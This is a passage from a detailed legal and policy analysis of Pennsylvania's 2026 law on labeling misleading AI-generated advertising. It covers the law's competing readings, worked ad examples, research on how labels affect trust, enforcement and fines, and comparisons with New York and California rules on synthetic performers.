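Sen. Nick Pisciottano, the bill's lead sponsor, described it broadly several times. On 6 May 2026, the day the committee adopted the narrower text, the Pennsylvania Senate Democrats quoted him as saying that Pennsylvanians deserve to know when AI has generated the content they see. According to O'Neill, Pisciottano said on the Senate floor that people should know whether an ad "was created by a person or generated by AI", and that advertisers using synthetic content would have to disclose it. After the bill passed, he told CBS News that companies running AI-generated ads online "have to put a disclaimer at the bottom". WHYY later compared those remarks with the text.

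Some of his other statements are narrower. When the Senate passed the bill in June, he said it would protect people from "scams and false advertising", according to City & State's *6 bills passed by PA lawmakers this week* (2026). After the final vote in October, he said consumers deserve to know if a company uses AI "to create a false impression about a product or service", according to Stanciuc. In November, he told WHYY that the law was specific to AI content that creates a false consumer perception.

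Pisciottano may not see any conflict here. In the same WHYY interview, he said he had wanted a law because AI-made photos and videos were becoming harder to tell from real ones, which made it easier to cheat people. One of his press releases, which O'Neill quotes, gives the example of an AI image that shoppers might mistake for "an actual product". If he thinks that mistaking an AI image for a photograph of the product is itself a false perception, most of his statements are consistent and support the broad reading. His example doesn't prove this, because it is ambiguous. An ad for a product that doesn't exist, like the teapot, needs a label on either reading, but an ad for a real product that looks just like its picture needs one only on the broad reading.

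Gov. Josh Shapiro wrote on Facebook that the law covered "any advertisement" using AI. That goes further than even the broad reading, which wouldn't cover an AI-generated jingle or an AI-generated sunset behind a real car. An advertiser who relied on the post would add many labels that the Act doesn't require.

A co-sponsor described the bill much more narrowly, as aimed at AI content that makes a product "appear better than it ...". That phrase suggests that exaggerated quality counts, which would weaken the burger chain's case. But the description may be too narrow, because some misleading pictures make a product look different but no better. An AI picture that shows a gray sofa as blue could mislead a buyer who would have liked either color. O'Neill doesn't name the co-sponsor, and FastDemocracy (2025), a site that tracks legislation, lists at least a dozen people who could have made the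 remark.

The senator who objected to the word "false" in the floor debate, whom O'Neill also leaves unnamed, said that the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what". This is a good objection, and the two readings answer it differently. On the narrow reading, a court compares the customer's idea of the product with the product itself. On the broad reading, it also compares the customer's idea of the picture with how the advertiser made it. An advertiser could use the same objection to challenge the law as unconstitutionally vague. Legislators may have left the wording alone because they thought the meaning was obvious, preferred to leave it to the courts, or wanted to avoid reopening a compromise that had taken months to reach.

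None of these remarks would carry much weight in court. Under Pennsylvania's Statutory Construction Act, judges follow a statute's wording when it is clear. When it isn't, they may consider the problem the legislature wanted to solve, earlier laws on the subject, the consequences of each reading and the legislative history. Floor remarks are part of that history, but Pennsylvania courts have usually been wary of them because one senator can't speak for everyone who voted. A sponsor's explanation before the vote is more useful than an opponent's complaint, and both are more useful than an interview given after the bill became law. Shapiro's post is even weaker evidence, since he didn't write the text or vote on it.

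The changes between drafts are more reliable evidence, because every member voted on the final wording and could see what it replaced. These changes and the reference to "the goods or services" make the narrow reading somewhat more likely. A court troubled by how little the label would then accomplish could still choose the broad reading, citing the exemptions and the sponsor's remarks.

### Both readings applied to four ads

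The two readings often lead to the same result, and they clearly differ on only one of the four ads below. The table assumes that AI's part in each ad is large enough to count as synthetic content, that no exemption applies and that the advertiser knew the relevant facts.

| Ad | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| An AI image that matches the restaurant's real dish | Label | No label |
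| An AI image that flatters the dish | Label | Label, if diners would expect something noticeably better than they get |
| A testimonial from an AI-made customer | Unclear | Label if the testimonial misdescribes the product; otherwise doubtful |
| A photograph of a real product in an AI-made landscape | Label only if the landscape misleads buyers about the product | The same |

The restaurant examples come from the dispute in Philadelphia, where WHYY collected different kinds of complaints. Djour Philly objected that customers can't decide where to eat if even the first look at a place is false. One Reddit user thought restaurants should hire local photographers instead, and others couldn't see why a restaurant would choose AI over pictures of its own food.

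The Act doesn't address all of these complaints. A photographer who loses work to an image generator has a real grievance, but a restaurant that stops hiring photographers hasn't misled anyone about its food. The complaint that people can no longer tell real pictures from fake ones supports the broad reading. The complaint that a restaurant is selling "false goods" fits the narrow one if the food or the dining room differs from the picture.

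Suppose a restaurant describes its noodle soup to an image generator and keeps trying until the picture matches what the kitchen serves. The picture needs a label on the broad reading, because diners think they are looking at a photograph of the soup, but not on the narrow reading, because they will get the soup they expect. WHYY suggests that restaurants may no longer be able to deny using AI after 21 December. That overstates the Act's effect even on the broad reading, since the Act requires labels on ads and doesn't make a restaurant answer questions from strangers online.

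If the picture instead shows twice as much pork as the kitchen serves, the restaurant needs a label on both readings. It is harder to decide how much a picture can flatter the food before it becomes misleading. Bowls of soup vary, and diners know that restaurants advertise with their best-looking food. A court could compare the picture with an average bowl, with the best bowl the kitchen ever produces, or with a skilled photographer's picture of a real one. Comparing it with an average bowl would make nearly every attractive picture misleading. It would be fairer to ask what a reasonable diner would expect after seeing the picture, which allows for some flattery but not for pork that the restaurant doesn't serve. An official could test this by ordering the soup a few times, ideally soon after the ad ran, because a restaurant can easily change its portions.

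An AI-generated testimonial may not need a label even if the customer in it is invented. Suppose a roofing company runs an AI-generated video of a nonexistent homeowner who praises its work. Viewers are misled about whether the homeowner is real, but the false perception has to concern the goods or services, and the roofing may be excellent. If the homeowner says that the roof survived a hailstorm, and none of the company's roofs has been through one, the video misrepresents the service and needs a label under either reading. If the homeowner only says that the crew was friendly, and it usually is, the narrow reading probably doesn't require a label. The broad reading may not require one either, because O'Neill describes it as covering AI that depicts a product, and this video depicts a customer.

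An official could answer that a testimonial is valuable because it seems to come from someone independent, so a fake one gives a false impression of the service's authenticity. That stretches the word "authenticity", though less than it may seem, because people choose roofers largely by reputation. The argument is easier to make when the company presents the person in the video as part of what it sells. If a fitness company presents an AI-generated woman as the coach who will train its customers, but no such coach works there, it has misled them about the nature of the service. Other laws matter more for fake customers. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned testimonials from people who don't exist, and a customer in an ad with an AI label would still be invented.

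A photograph of a real product against an AI-made landscape is usually the easiest case. If a company adds an AI-made lawn to a photograph of a garden chair, AI has neither changed nor depicted the chair, so the company needs no label on either reading. The result changes if the landscape affects what buyers believe about the product. Suppose a company uses AI to place a photograph of its bottled water beside an alpine spring. If the water comes from a city's public supply, buyers have a false idea of its origin, even though the bottle is shown accurately. The company would need a label on both readings, but buyers who read it would still not know where the water came from.

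## The required label and what labels do

When an ad needs a label, the advertiser must state that the ad "contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence", according to Loeb & Loeb, which quotes the Act. The label must appear in the same medium as the content, the first time consumers see or hear it. Where technically feasible, the label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. It must also be clear and conspicuous, and the Act has separate standards for audio, screens and print.

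### Wording, timing and placement

As introduced, House Bill 95 required the label to state only that AI generated the content. The Act's label adds "modified or" because the law now also covers real pictures that AI has changed. The longer wording is accurate for more ads, but it doesn't distinguish generated content from modified content. A buyer who sees it on a house listing can't tell whether AI generated the house or only replaced brown grass in a real photo.

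An advertiser might prefer a more precise label, such as "AI replaced the lawn in this photo". A court could accept that wording, since the Act seems to specify the information the label must give consumers, not the exact words. A badge with only the letters "AI" is riskier because it leaves out what AI did. The safest course is to use the Act's own words and add any detail after them.

The timing rule bars a label that consumers see only after the synthetic content, such as a line in the closing seconds of a video or on the page that opens after a click. It could also mean that an advertiser may drop the label for anyone who has already seen it. But advertisers rarely know who has seen an ad, so in practice they will have to label every copy.

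The same-medium rule is harder to apply when an ad combines sound and pictures. Suppose a furniture store films its real sofas and adds a cloned voice that describes them falsely. According to Loeb & Loeb, the label must be in the same medium as the content. The synthetic content here is audio, so the store would need a spoken label. Stanciuc says the label must be in the same medium as the ad, in which case a caption on the video might be enough. Loeb & Loeb's version is closer to House Bill 95 and makes more sense for people who listen without watching. A store that wants to be safe can use both a spoken label and a caption.

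To make a label permanent, an advertiser can put it in the image or recording itself. A caption beneath a social media post disappears when someone saves the picture and reposts it, while text inside the picture usually survives. That text can still be lost if someone crops the picture or erases the text with an AI tool, which is presumably why the Act requires only what is technically feasible. No published account of the Act explains how much effort "extraordinarily difficult" implies.

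Pennsylvania's label is for consumers, so a hidden watermark wouldn't be enough. NIST, the US standards agency, counts watermarking among the ways to label synthetic content, but many watermarks are detectable only by software. A separate California law requires AI developers to embed a hidden record of the AI system, its version and the time of creation, and to offer users a visible label, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. Both must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, the same standard as Pennsylvania's. The hidden record could help an advertiser find out whether a picture it has licensed came from AI.

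### Audio, screen and print

The fullest version of the "clear and conspicuous" standard is in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's January 2025 text of House Bill 95. The Act's rules, as Stanciuc summarizes them, follow it closely. House Bill 95 also required that a label in any format not contradict the information around it. If the label explained or clarified something in the ad, it had to be nearby and unobscured.

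In audio, the label must be loud and slow enough for listeners to understand. A label read as fast as the legal notices at the end of many radio car ads would fail, and putting it at the end would also be too late. A podcast host who reads the label at normal speed would meet the standard, but one who reads it over loud music might not.

On a screen, the label must stay up long enough for a consumer to read it. House Bill 95 also required a suitable size and shade. Neither text seems to set a minimum number of seconds or a type size, so a label that complies on a television could still be too small to comply on a phone. An advertiser that runs one video on both should design the label for the phone.

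In print, the type must contrast with the background, and House Bill 95 also required a noticeable size and location. Pale gray letters on a white brochure would fail. Labeling is harder when a hotel brochure mixes real and AI-made pictures. A short line under each AI-made picture is safer and tells guests more than a single notice on the back cover. Guests would see the pictures before that notice and wouldn't know which ones it referred to.

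These standards set the result a label must achieve and let the advertiser decide how to achieve it. A rule that required 12-point type for three seconds would be easier to follow and enforce, but it would work badly in some formats. Because the standards are flexible, a small business can't be certain its label is good enough until an official or a court has looked at it.

### A six-second video ad

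Suppose the shop with the vinyl jackets buys a six-second ad that plays before online videos. The first two seconds show an AI-generated man walking through rain in a jacket with a convincing leather grain. The next two show an AI-generated close-up of the sleeve. The ad ends with the shop's logo and a price, while a human actor reads, "Ready for winter. Sixty dollars, this week only."

The shop first has to work out which parts are synthetic. The man and the sleeve are, but the voice isn't, so the label belongs on the screen. The wording could be "This ad contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence." An adult reading silently at about four words a second needs three seconds to read those twelve words, and longer if they are also watching the man in the rain.

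The label has to appear from the first frame, because the synthetic content starts there. The shop could remove it when the logo appears, but leaving it up for all six seconds helps slow readers and has no downside. White letters on a solid dark band would stay legible as the picture changes. The shop should keep the band away from the corner where the video player puts its "skip" button, and test it on a small phone. Then it should export the video with the band as part of the picture, because viewers can switch off a caption track.

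Last, the shop should check the script against the label, because an actor's line such as "See the real thing up close" would contradict it. Even a perfect label wouldn't excuse the false leather grain.

The ad would be much harder to label if the voice were the synthetic part. The same twelve words take nearly five seconds to say at a normal pace, which would leave about one second to advertise the jacket.

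### The NetChoice objection

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argued in an October 2026 letter that such detailed rules burden short videos, small display ads and audio spots, according to MediaPost.

The label's length supports NetChoice's objection for some formats. On a common phone banner, 320 pixels wide and 50 high, the twelve-word label would fill two lines of small type and take up more than half the space. In a fifteen-second radio spot, it would use about a third of the airtime. The burden is minor in a one-minute spot or a full-page magazine ad.

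One answer in the supporters' case for the Act is that the duty is limited. Pisciottano told WHYY that he wanted "some kind of reasonable rules" so that people would know what they were looking at. The final text covers only misleading content, so an advertiser with no room for the label can instead change the ad so that it doesn't mislead. The Chamber was also less worried than NetChoice about the format, and Riggleman's memo listed the clearer disclosure rules as a point in the bill's favor.

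The strength of this answer depends on what counts as a false impression. If the Act covers only ads that misrepresent the product, NetChoice's complaint is weak, because no advertiser needs to be able to pass off vinyl as leather in a six-second ad. Federal Trade Commission staff took a similarly strict view in *.com Disclosures* (2013), their guidance on online ads. They said advertisers shouldn't run an ad in a format with no room for a clear disclosure if the ad would deceive people without one. But the complaint is much stronger if the Act also covers accurate AI pictures, because a bakery with an accurate AI picture of its cake would have to give up half its banner to the label or pay a photographer.

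Legislators could have avoided most of the problem by allowing a short form, such as "AI-generated image" on small ads or "AI voice" on the radio. These phrases are also more specific than the full sentence. Whether the burden is heavy enough to make the Act unconstitutional is a separate question of free speech law.

### Whether the label corrects the right mistake

Some older advertising labels correct one specific false belief. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* gives the example of "actor portrayal". Advertisers add the phrase when viewers would otherwise mistake an actor for a real customer describing a real experience, such as a patient who has taken the advertised drug. California doesn't require every ad that uses actors to disclose it.

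California's new label for synthetic performers is nearly as specific. Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next* gives "no human performer is depicted" as one acceptable wording. Pennsylvania's label mentions only the use of AI, so it would not correct the jacket ad, which would need a label saying "This jacket is vinyl".

Experiments suggest that people understand this kind of wording literally. For *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which labels fitted different kinds of content. Participants generally matched phrases such as "AI generated" to anything AI had made, whether or not it was misleading. They associated "manipulated" and "deepfake" more with misleading content. The study didn't test Pennsylvania's "modified or generated using artificial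 intelligence", but that wording is much closer to "AI generated" than to "manipulated" or "deepfake". Viewers would probably learn from it that AI was involved, but not that they should distrust the product picture in particular.

A label might still make people more careful, but only if they notice it and then become more doubtful about the ads that deserve it without losing trust in the others.

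### Whether people notice labels

Research on older labels gives reason to doubt that people will notice the new one. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) studied labels on native ads, which are paid articles that look like news. In their first experiment, fewer than one in ten of 242 participants recognized the article as advertising. In a second, they tracked the eye movements of 60 people and found that far more readers noticed a label in the middle of the page than one at the top, where readers had learned to ignore banners.

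That finding suggests a problem with the rule that a label must appear as soon as the content does. An advertiser could comply by putting the label at the top of a web page, where many people won't look. The general requirement that a label be noticeable should prevent this, but only if officials consider how people read. Native ads are an imperfect comparison, though, because their publishers want them to blend in.

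*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage et al., 2025) tested ten designs of AI label on social media posts with 911 participants. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but didn't significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share the posts. Trust in the label varied with its design. People in a study pay more attention than they do while scrolling past an ad, and none of these participants was deciding whether to buy anything.

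### Labels in commercial ads

Most experiments find that disclosing AI makes people trust an advertiser less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people react when someone admits to using AI at work. In one, participants acting as investors trusted a company about 18% less if it disclosed using AI in its advertising. Participants mostly judged written scenarios, in which the use of AI was hard to miss. A small line of text under a picture of a sofa would probably have a weaker effect.

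Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. This gives advertisers a reason to add a label even if they doubt that the Act requires one. The Philadelphia restaurants that diners accused of using AI pictures might have lost less goodwill if they had labeled the pictures from the start. But an advertiser that expects nobody to find out still does best by leaving the label off.

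*The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Todri and colleagues, 2025) found that ads AI created from scratch worked better than ads by human experts, but that disclosing AI's part made them less effective. Advertisers who use AI therefore have a reason not to disclose it, which is an argument for making the label compulsory.

The advertising industry has published more favorable results. In a 2024 study, Yahoo and the agency group Publicis Media reported that noticing an AI disclosure raised trust in the company by 96% and made the ad more appealing. The figure is hard to reconcile with the experiments. One likely reason is that people who notice a label differ from people who don't. They may have looked at the ad longer because they already liked it or the brand. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a label. Both companies also sell advertising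 services and benefit if clients feel comfortable using AI.

Diners should trust an ad less if it shows twice as much pork as the restaurant serves, so a fall in trust isn't necessarily a bad result. None of these commercial studies shows whether labels help buyers tell accurate product pictures from misleading ones. To test that, researchers could show people labeled and unlabeled pictures of real products, some accurate and some not, and ask what they expect to receive. The closest evidence comes from news and social media.

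### What happens to accurate content

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. They found that labeling a news headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and want to share it less, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false".

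This happened because participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. Pennsylvania's label covers both generated and modified content, so buyers could make the same mistake about pictures. If a seller used AI to change one wall in a photograph of a real apartment, people might think the apartment doesn't exist. A more specific label would reduce that risk.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to product pictures in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. They showed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe images alongside claims, some true and some false. Participants relied too heavily on the labels and were less likely to believe a true claim when it came with a labeled AI image.

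A bakery with an accurate AI picture of its cake could suffer in the same way, because customers might expect a worse cake than they would get and go elsewhere. The jacket shop would lose trust too, and deserve to, but customers couldn't tell the two cases apart. The size of the loss is uncertain, because people already expect some flattery from ads and may trust them less than they trust news.

Warnings can also fail when people believe them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with several hundred people in all. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who accepted that it was fake.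 A confession is more dramatic than a picture of a burger, but a diner could also know that AI made the picture and still order the burger because it looks thick.

### Labels in political ads

Researchers have tested AI labels on political ads partly because many states already require them. In 2024, Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy published *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates*. About a thousand people watched ads for fictional candidates, some with labels based on the wording in state laws. Participants thought less of a candidate whose ad carried a label, even if the candidate had used AI harmlessly. When the ad attacked an opponent, the label hurt the attacker and did little to protect the opponent.

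The last result is a problem for any law meant to shield candidates from deepfakes, including the labeling requirement that Pennsylvania's House proposed for campaign ads. A candidate who loses votes because of a fake video gains little if viewers also think less of whoever made it. That penalty may still deter campaigns from making such videos, but it also applies to harmless uses of AI. For example, a campaign could lose support for disclosing that it used AI to draw a map.

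The New York University experiment probably overstates the effect of labels in a real election. Its participants knew nothing about the candidates except what the ads told them, so a label could make a large difference. Voters who have supported a party for years are harder to sway. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) found some evidence of this in a study of more than 7,000 Americans, *Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban*. People strongly disapproved of deceptive AI in campaigns, but learning that a real party had used it didn't make them like the party less. Participants read about the deception rather than seeing a label on an ad, so the study suggests a limit to the New York University result but doesn't refute it.

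Researchers later tested whether a label makes the message itself less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants were told that AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

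This is compatible with the New York University experiment, because people can think less of a candidate for using AI and still be persuaded by what the ad says. But the policy messages were text, and an argument can be good no matter who wrote it. A fake video persuades people by seeming to record a real event, so a label should matter more for video. Even so, Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that a label wouldn't remove the video's effect.

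### Whether unlabeled content gains credibility

Labels can also change what people think of unlabeled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put fact-checking warnings on some false headlines. Participants became slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. The effect disappeared in a second experiment that also marked true headlines as verified.

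Höltervennhoff and colleagues similarly found that participants who had seen labels on AI images were more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabeled, human-made images. The participants seem to have reasoned that a real photograph made the claim more trustworthy, although real photographs can mislead too.

Buyers could easily make this mistake under the Act. It doesn't require a label from a used-car dealer who paints rust out of a photo by hand or photographs a different car. If labels become common, buyers may trust both pictures more than they do now. Many AI pictures will also have no label, because they are accurate, they appear in an ad that misleads nobody about the product, or the advertiser has broken the law. A buyer who believes the governor's statement that any ad using AI must disclose it could mistake them all for photographs.

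## Enforcement, fines and the laws of New York and California

The state attorney general and the county district attorneys can enforce the Act by asking a court for an injunction ordering the advertiser to stop, or by bringing a civil action for a fine. Stanciuc reports that the court can impose a fine of up to $3,000, plus attorney fees and court costs. An automated summary on PolicyRisk also lists damages, which Stanciuc doesn't mention.

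Consumers reportedly have no right to sue under the Act, because the amendment that Riggleman supported for the Chamber limited enforcement to officials. A court is unlikely to infer such a right, because the legislature moved the bill out of a statute that already had one. Someone who sees an unlabeled ad can complain to the attorney general's Bureau of Consumer Protection, but can't force the bureau to act.

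In November 2026, WHYY described enforcement as an open question. The attorney general seems more likely than a district attorney to bring the first case, because district attorneys spend most of their time on crime and many ads run in several counties.

### What the $3,000 ceiling applies to

Published accounts of the Act don't make clear whether the $3,000 maximum applies per ad, per violation or per lawsuit. Stanciuc gives the figure without a unit, while PolicyRisk's summary lists it as "per violation". That is plausible, because the consumer protection law sets its own penalties per violation and Senate Bill 806 began as an amendment to that law. But if the words "per violation" aren't in the Act, an advertiser could argue that legislators left them out on purpose. Pennsylvania courts read penal provisions strictly, which would help the advertiser.

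Even with a cap on the fine per violation, a court has to decide what counts as one violation. Suppose the shop with the vinyl jackets runs ten online ads, each with four AI-generated pictures that make the vinyl look like leather. It posts every ad on three platforms, and none of the 40 pictures has a label.

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The lawsuit | 1 | $3,000 |
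| Each ad | 10 | $30,000 |
| Each posting of an ad | 30 | $90,000 |
| Each picture | 40 | $120,000 |

Counting ads rather than pictures fits the wording of the label best. The label has to tell consumers that the ad contains AI content, so one label could cover all four pictures, and leaving it out is arguably one failure. An official could argue for counting pictures because the label must appear when consumers first see the content, and each picture is separate content. If the shop had run each picture as its own ad, both methods would give $120,000.

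A limit on fines for the whole lawsuit would have odd results. The shop would risk no more for 40 misleading pictures than for one. An official could try to avoid the limit by suing over each ad separately, though a court would probably combine those suits.

### What the consumer protection law adds

The Act leaves older remedies in place, and these could cost the jacket shop more. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law* (1968), an official can seek an injunction against someone who "is using or is about to use" a deceptive practice, so the official can act before the ad runs. A court that grants a permanent injunction can also order the seller to give back money it made through the deception. If the shop sold 500 jackets at $60 each, that could be as much as $30,000. Willful violations can also bring civil penalties at the $1,000 and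 $3,000 rates described earlier.

Officials can settle such a case by accepting an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise, filed in court, to stop the practice. It can include repayments to customers. The company doesn't admit to breaking the law, which makes it easier to sign. Breaking the promise carries the same $5,000 penalty as ignoring an injunction under that law. A company that ignored an injunction under the 2026 Act alone would instead be in contempt of court, and a judge would decide the punishment.

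Buyers can also sue under the consumer protection law. A buyer who wins gets the amount of the loss or $100, whichever is greater, and the court can award up to three times the loss. Someone who paid $60 for a jacket worth $40 has lost $20. Three times that is only $60, so the buyer would get the $100 minimum. If all 500 buyers won that amount, the shop would owe $50,000. Few people would go to court alone over $20, but the court can also make the seller pay the buyer's lawyer, and a class action could combine the claims.

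To bring one of these suits, a buyer must have lost money or property and must have bought the goods mainly for personal, family or household use. Pennsylvania courts also require the buyer to have justifiably relied on the deception. A person who saw the jacket ad and bought nothing can't sue, and neither can a bar owner who bought the jackets as staff uniforms. A customer of the bakery with the accurate AI picture would have no loss to claim, because the cake matched the picture.

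An official's case can make buyers' cases easier. If a court issues a permanent injunction under the consumer protection law, buyers can use it as prima facie evidence, meaning it proves the unlawful practice unless the seller rebuts it. This rule covers only orders under that law, so an official suing under the 2026 Act has good reason to add a consumer protection claim.

Officials also seem likely to use the older law. State attorneys general already police AI products with long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

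### Whether $3,000 is just a business cost

A large advertiser might treat a $3,000 fine as a small addition to its advertising budget. Leaving the label off saves almost nothing in production costs, so the advertiser gains mainly from extra sales made because buyers don't see a label. Suppose the jacket shop expects 200 extra sales at a profit of $20 each, or $4,000 in all, and thinks it has a one in ten chance of facing a case. If the fine can't exceed $3,000, the expected fine is at most $300, and leaving the label off is profitable. If the court counts ads, the expected fine rises to at most $3,000, which is still less than the profit. If the court counts postings or pictures, the expected fine could exceed the profit.

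This calculation leaves out the other costs of losing, such as the state's legal fees. If the state's lawyers spent 50 hours on the case and the court valued their time at $300 an hour, the fees would come to $15,000, five times the smallest ceiling. But the court doesn't have to award fees, and a company that settles early may avoid most of them.

An injunction ordering a retailer to label or withdraw its AI pictures could disrupt the business for weeks if they make up its whole catalog. A furniture store that used one AI picture for a three-day sale would mainly risk a fine, because the sale would be over before a judge heard the case.

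The consumer protection law is the strongest answer to the criticism, because refunds and private suits grow with the number of buyers. But it applies only to ads that deceive people about what they are buying. If a court reads the Act broadly, the bakery must label even an accurate AI picture. The consumer protection law would seldom support a second claim over such a picture, so the Act's own remedies would be nearly the only deterrent. The criticism is therefore strongest for accurate pictures, where a missing label harms buyers least.

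A fixed ceiling also affects small businesses more. A $3,000 fine might wipe out a month's profit at a neighborhood restaurant, while a national chain would barely notice it. Judges can reduce the fine for the restaurant but can't exceed the ceiling for the chain. How much a large company pays in total depends largely on how a court counts violations and how often officials are willing to sue.

### Two laws about synthetic performers

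New York and California instead require advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, which are human figures in ads that look or sound real but don't correspond to any identifiable person. This requirement applies even if the ad describes the product accurately.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Senate Bill 8420-A on 11 December 2025, and it has applied since 9 June 2026 (Cooley, *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements*). California's Senate Bill 1050 passed on 31 August 2026, by 66 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1050*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom then signed it (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026), and it became Chapter 246 of that year's statutes on 16 September (CalMatters, *SB 1050*, 2026). It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the default date for non-urgency California bills that become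 law in September.

| | Pennsylvania | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI content that gives a false impression of the goods or services | A human-looking figure who is not an identifiable performer | A realistic human figure or voice that is not an identifiable person, if used prominently |
| Technology | AI | Generative AI or any software algorithm | Generative AI |
| Knowledge required | Knowing, reckless or willful conduct | Actual knowledge that the ad contains a synthetic performer | None in the official digest |
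| Media | Images, video and audio; text alone is exempt | Any medium, except audio ads | Visual and audio ads, including voiceovers |
| Main exceptions | Evident fiction; parody, satire, commentary and criticism | Some ads for creative works; AI translation of a human performer; publishers and broadcasters | Performers who aren't prominent; media companies, unless served with a court order |
| Penalties | Fine of up to $3,000, plus fees and costs | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for each later one | Those of the state's false advertising and unfair competition laws |

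New York's definition of a synthetic performer covers software that doesn't use AI, so a lifelike shopper that animators build by hand with ordinary visual-effects tools can count. The law doesn't define "performer", and Cooley thinks the term may cover digital extras as well as the main figure in an ad. The exception for creative works applies when the performer's role in the ad matches its role in the work. For example, a studio can advertise a video game with an AI-made character from the game without a label, but it would need a label if it invented a player to praise the game.

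New York's fines also depend on how violations are counted. Suppose each of the jacket shop's 40 pictures showed a synthetic model, and a court treated each picture as a violation. The shop would owe $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other 39, a total of $196,000. If "subsequent" violations are only those that follow an earlier penalty, the total would be $40,000, or $1,000 for each picture. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8420A* (2025) summarizes the penalties but doesn't explain which method applies.

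The first version of California's bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) analyzed in April, covered anyone who used a synthetic performer in creating or disseminating an ad. The final law is narrower. It applies to a person who creates the ad and causes its publication, and only if the performer is prominent. Greenspoon Marder explains that a prominent performer appears in the foreground while demonstrating or illustrating a product, narrating the ad, or delivering its sales message.

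In August, TechNet (2026) asked California legislators to narrow the bill further by requiring a label only if the performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim or characteristic of the product. That would have brought the bill close to the narrow reading of Pennsylvania's Act, but the legislature kept the test based on performers. TechNet also asked legislators to restore an earlier version's exemption for audio ads, which was like New York's. Like NetChoice, it objected to the airtime that a spoken label uses. Its other argument, that synthetic performers cause the least concern in audio, is less convincing, because an AI voice can take work from a voice actor just as an AI figure can take work from a model. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members do both kinds of work, strongly supported the bill.

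The published summaries of California's law list no fine specific to it. A violation exposes the advertiser to claims under two older laws, the False Advertising Law and the Unfair Competition Law. Each allows officials to seek up to $2,500 per violation, and people who have lost money can sue for restitution and an injunction. False advertising is also a misdemeanor in California, and the bill expands the scope of a crime, according to the official digest.

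California courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that allow very large fines. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted them by the number of people who heard the false claims. If a court counted the viewers of a popular online video with a synthetic performer the same way, the maximum fine would be enormous, although judges have discretion to set a much lower one.

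### One spokesperson under three laws

Suppose a company films its coffee flask and uses AI to generate a woman holding it. She looks real but resembles nobody in particular. She truthfully tells viewers that the flask keeps coffee hot for eight hours.

In Pennsylvania, the woman is synthetic content, but viewers get an accurate idea of the flask, so the company doesn't need a label on the narrow reading of the Act. It probably doesn't need one on the broad reading either, because AI generated the woman and not the product. The argument that a fake customer gives a false impression of authenticity is weak if she only demonstrates the flask. If AI had also generated the flask, however accurately, the broad reading would require a label.

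New York requires a label if the company knows that the woman is synthetic, which it would know if it had made the ad itself. California requires one because she demonstrates the product in the foreground. Neither rule depends on whether the flask keeps coffee hot for eight hours.

If the company removes the woman and uses AI to make its factory-made flask look hand-hammered, Pennsylvania requires a label because the ad misleads buyers about the flask. The New York and California laws don't apply because the ad no longer includes a performer, but the company may still have broken ordinary false advertising laws in all three states.

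New York and California treat other changes to the ad differently. Only California requires a label if the company uses just the woman's voice in a radio spot, and only New York requires one if animators create her without AI. If the company moves her to a crowd in the background and someone else holds the flask, California's law no longer applies, but New York's still might.

Neither law would cover a copy of a famous actor, because viewers could identify the person. Laws on the use of someone's likeness cover that, and Newsom signed a separate bill on digital replicas, Senate Bill 1111, in the same session.

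It is easier to tell when an ad needs a label under the New York and California laws, as it would have been under Pielli's broad rule, because the decision depends less on the advertiser's judgment. But the two states require labels on some ads that mislead nobody about what is for sale, and their labels don't help a buyer who sees a fake picture of a jacket or a plate of food.

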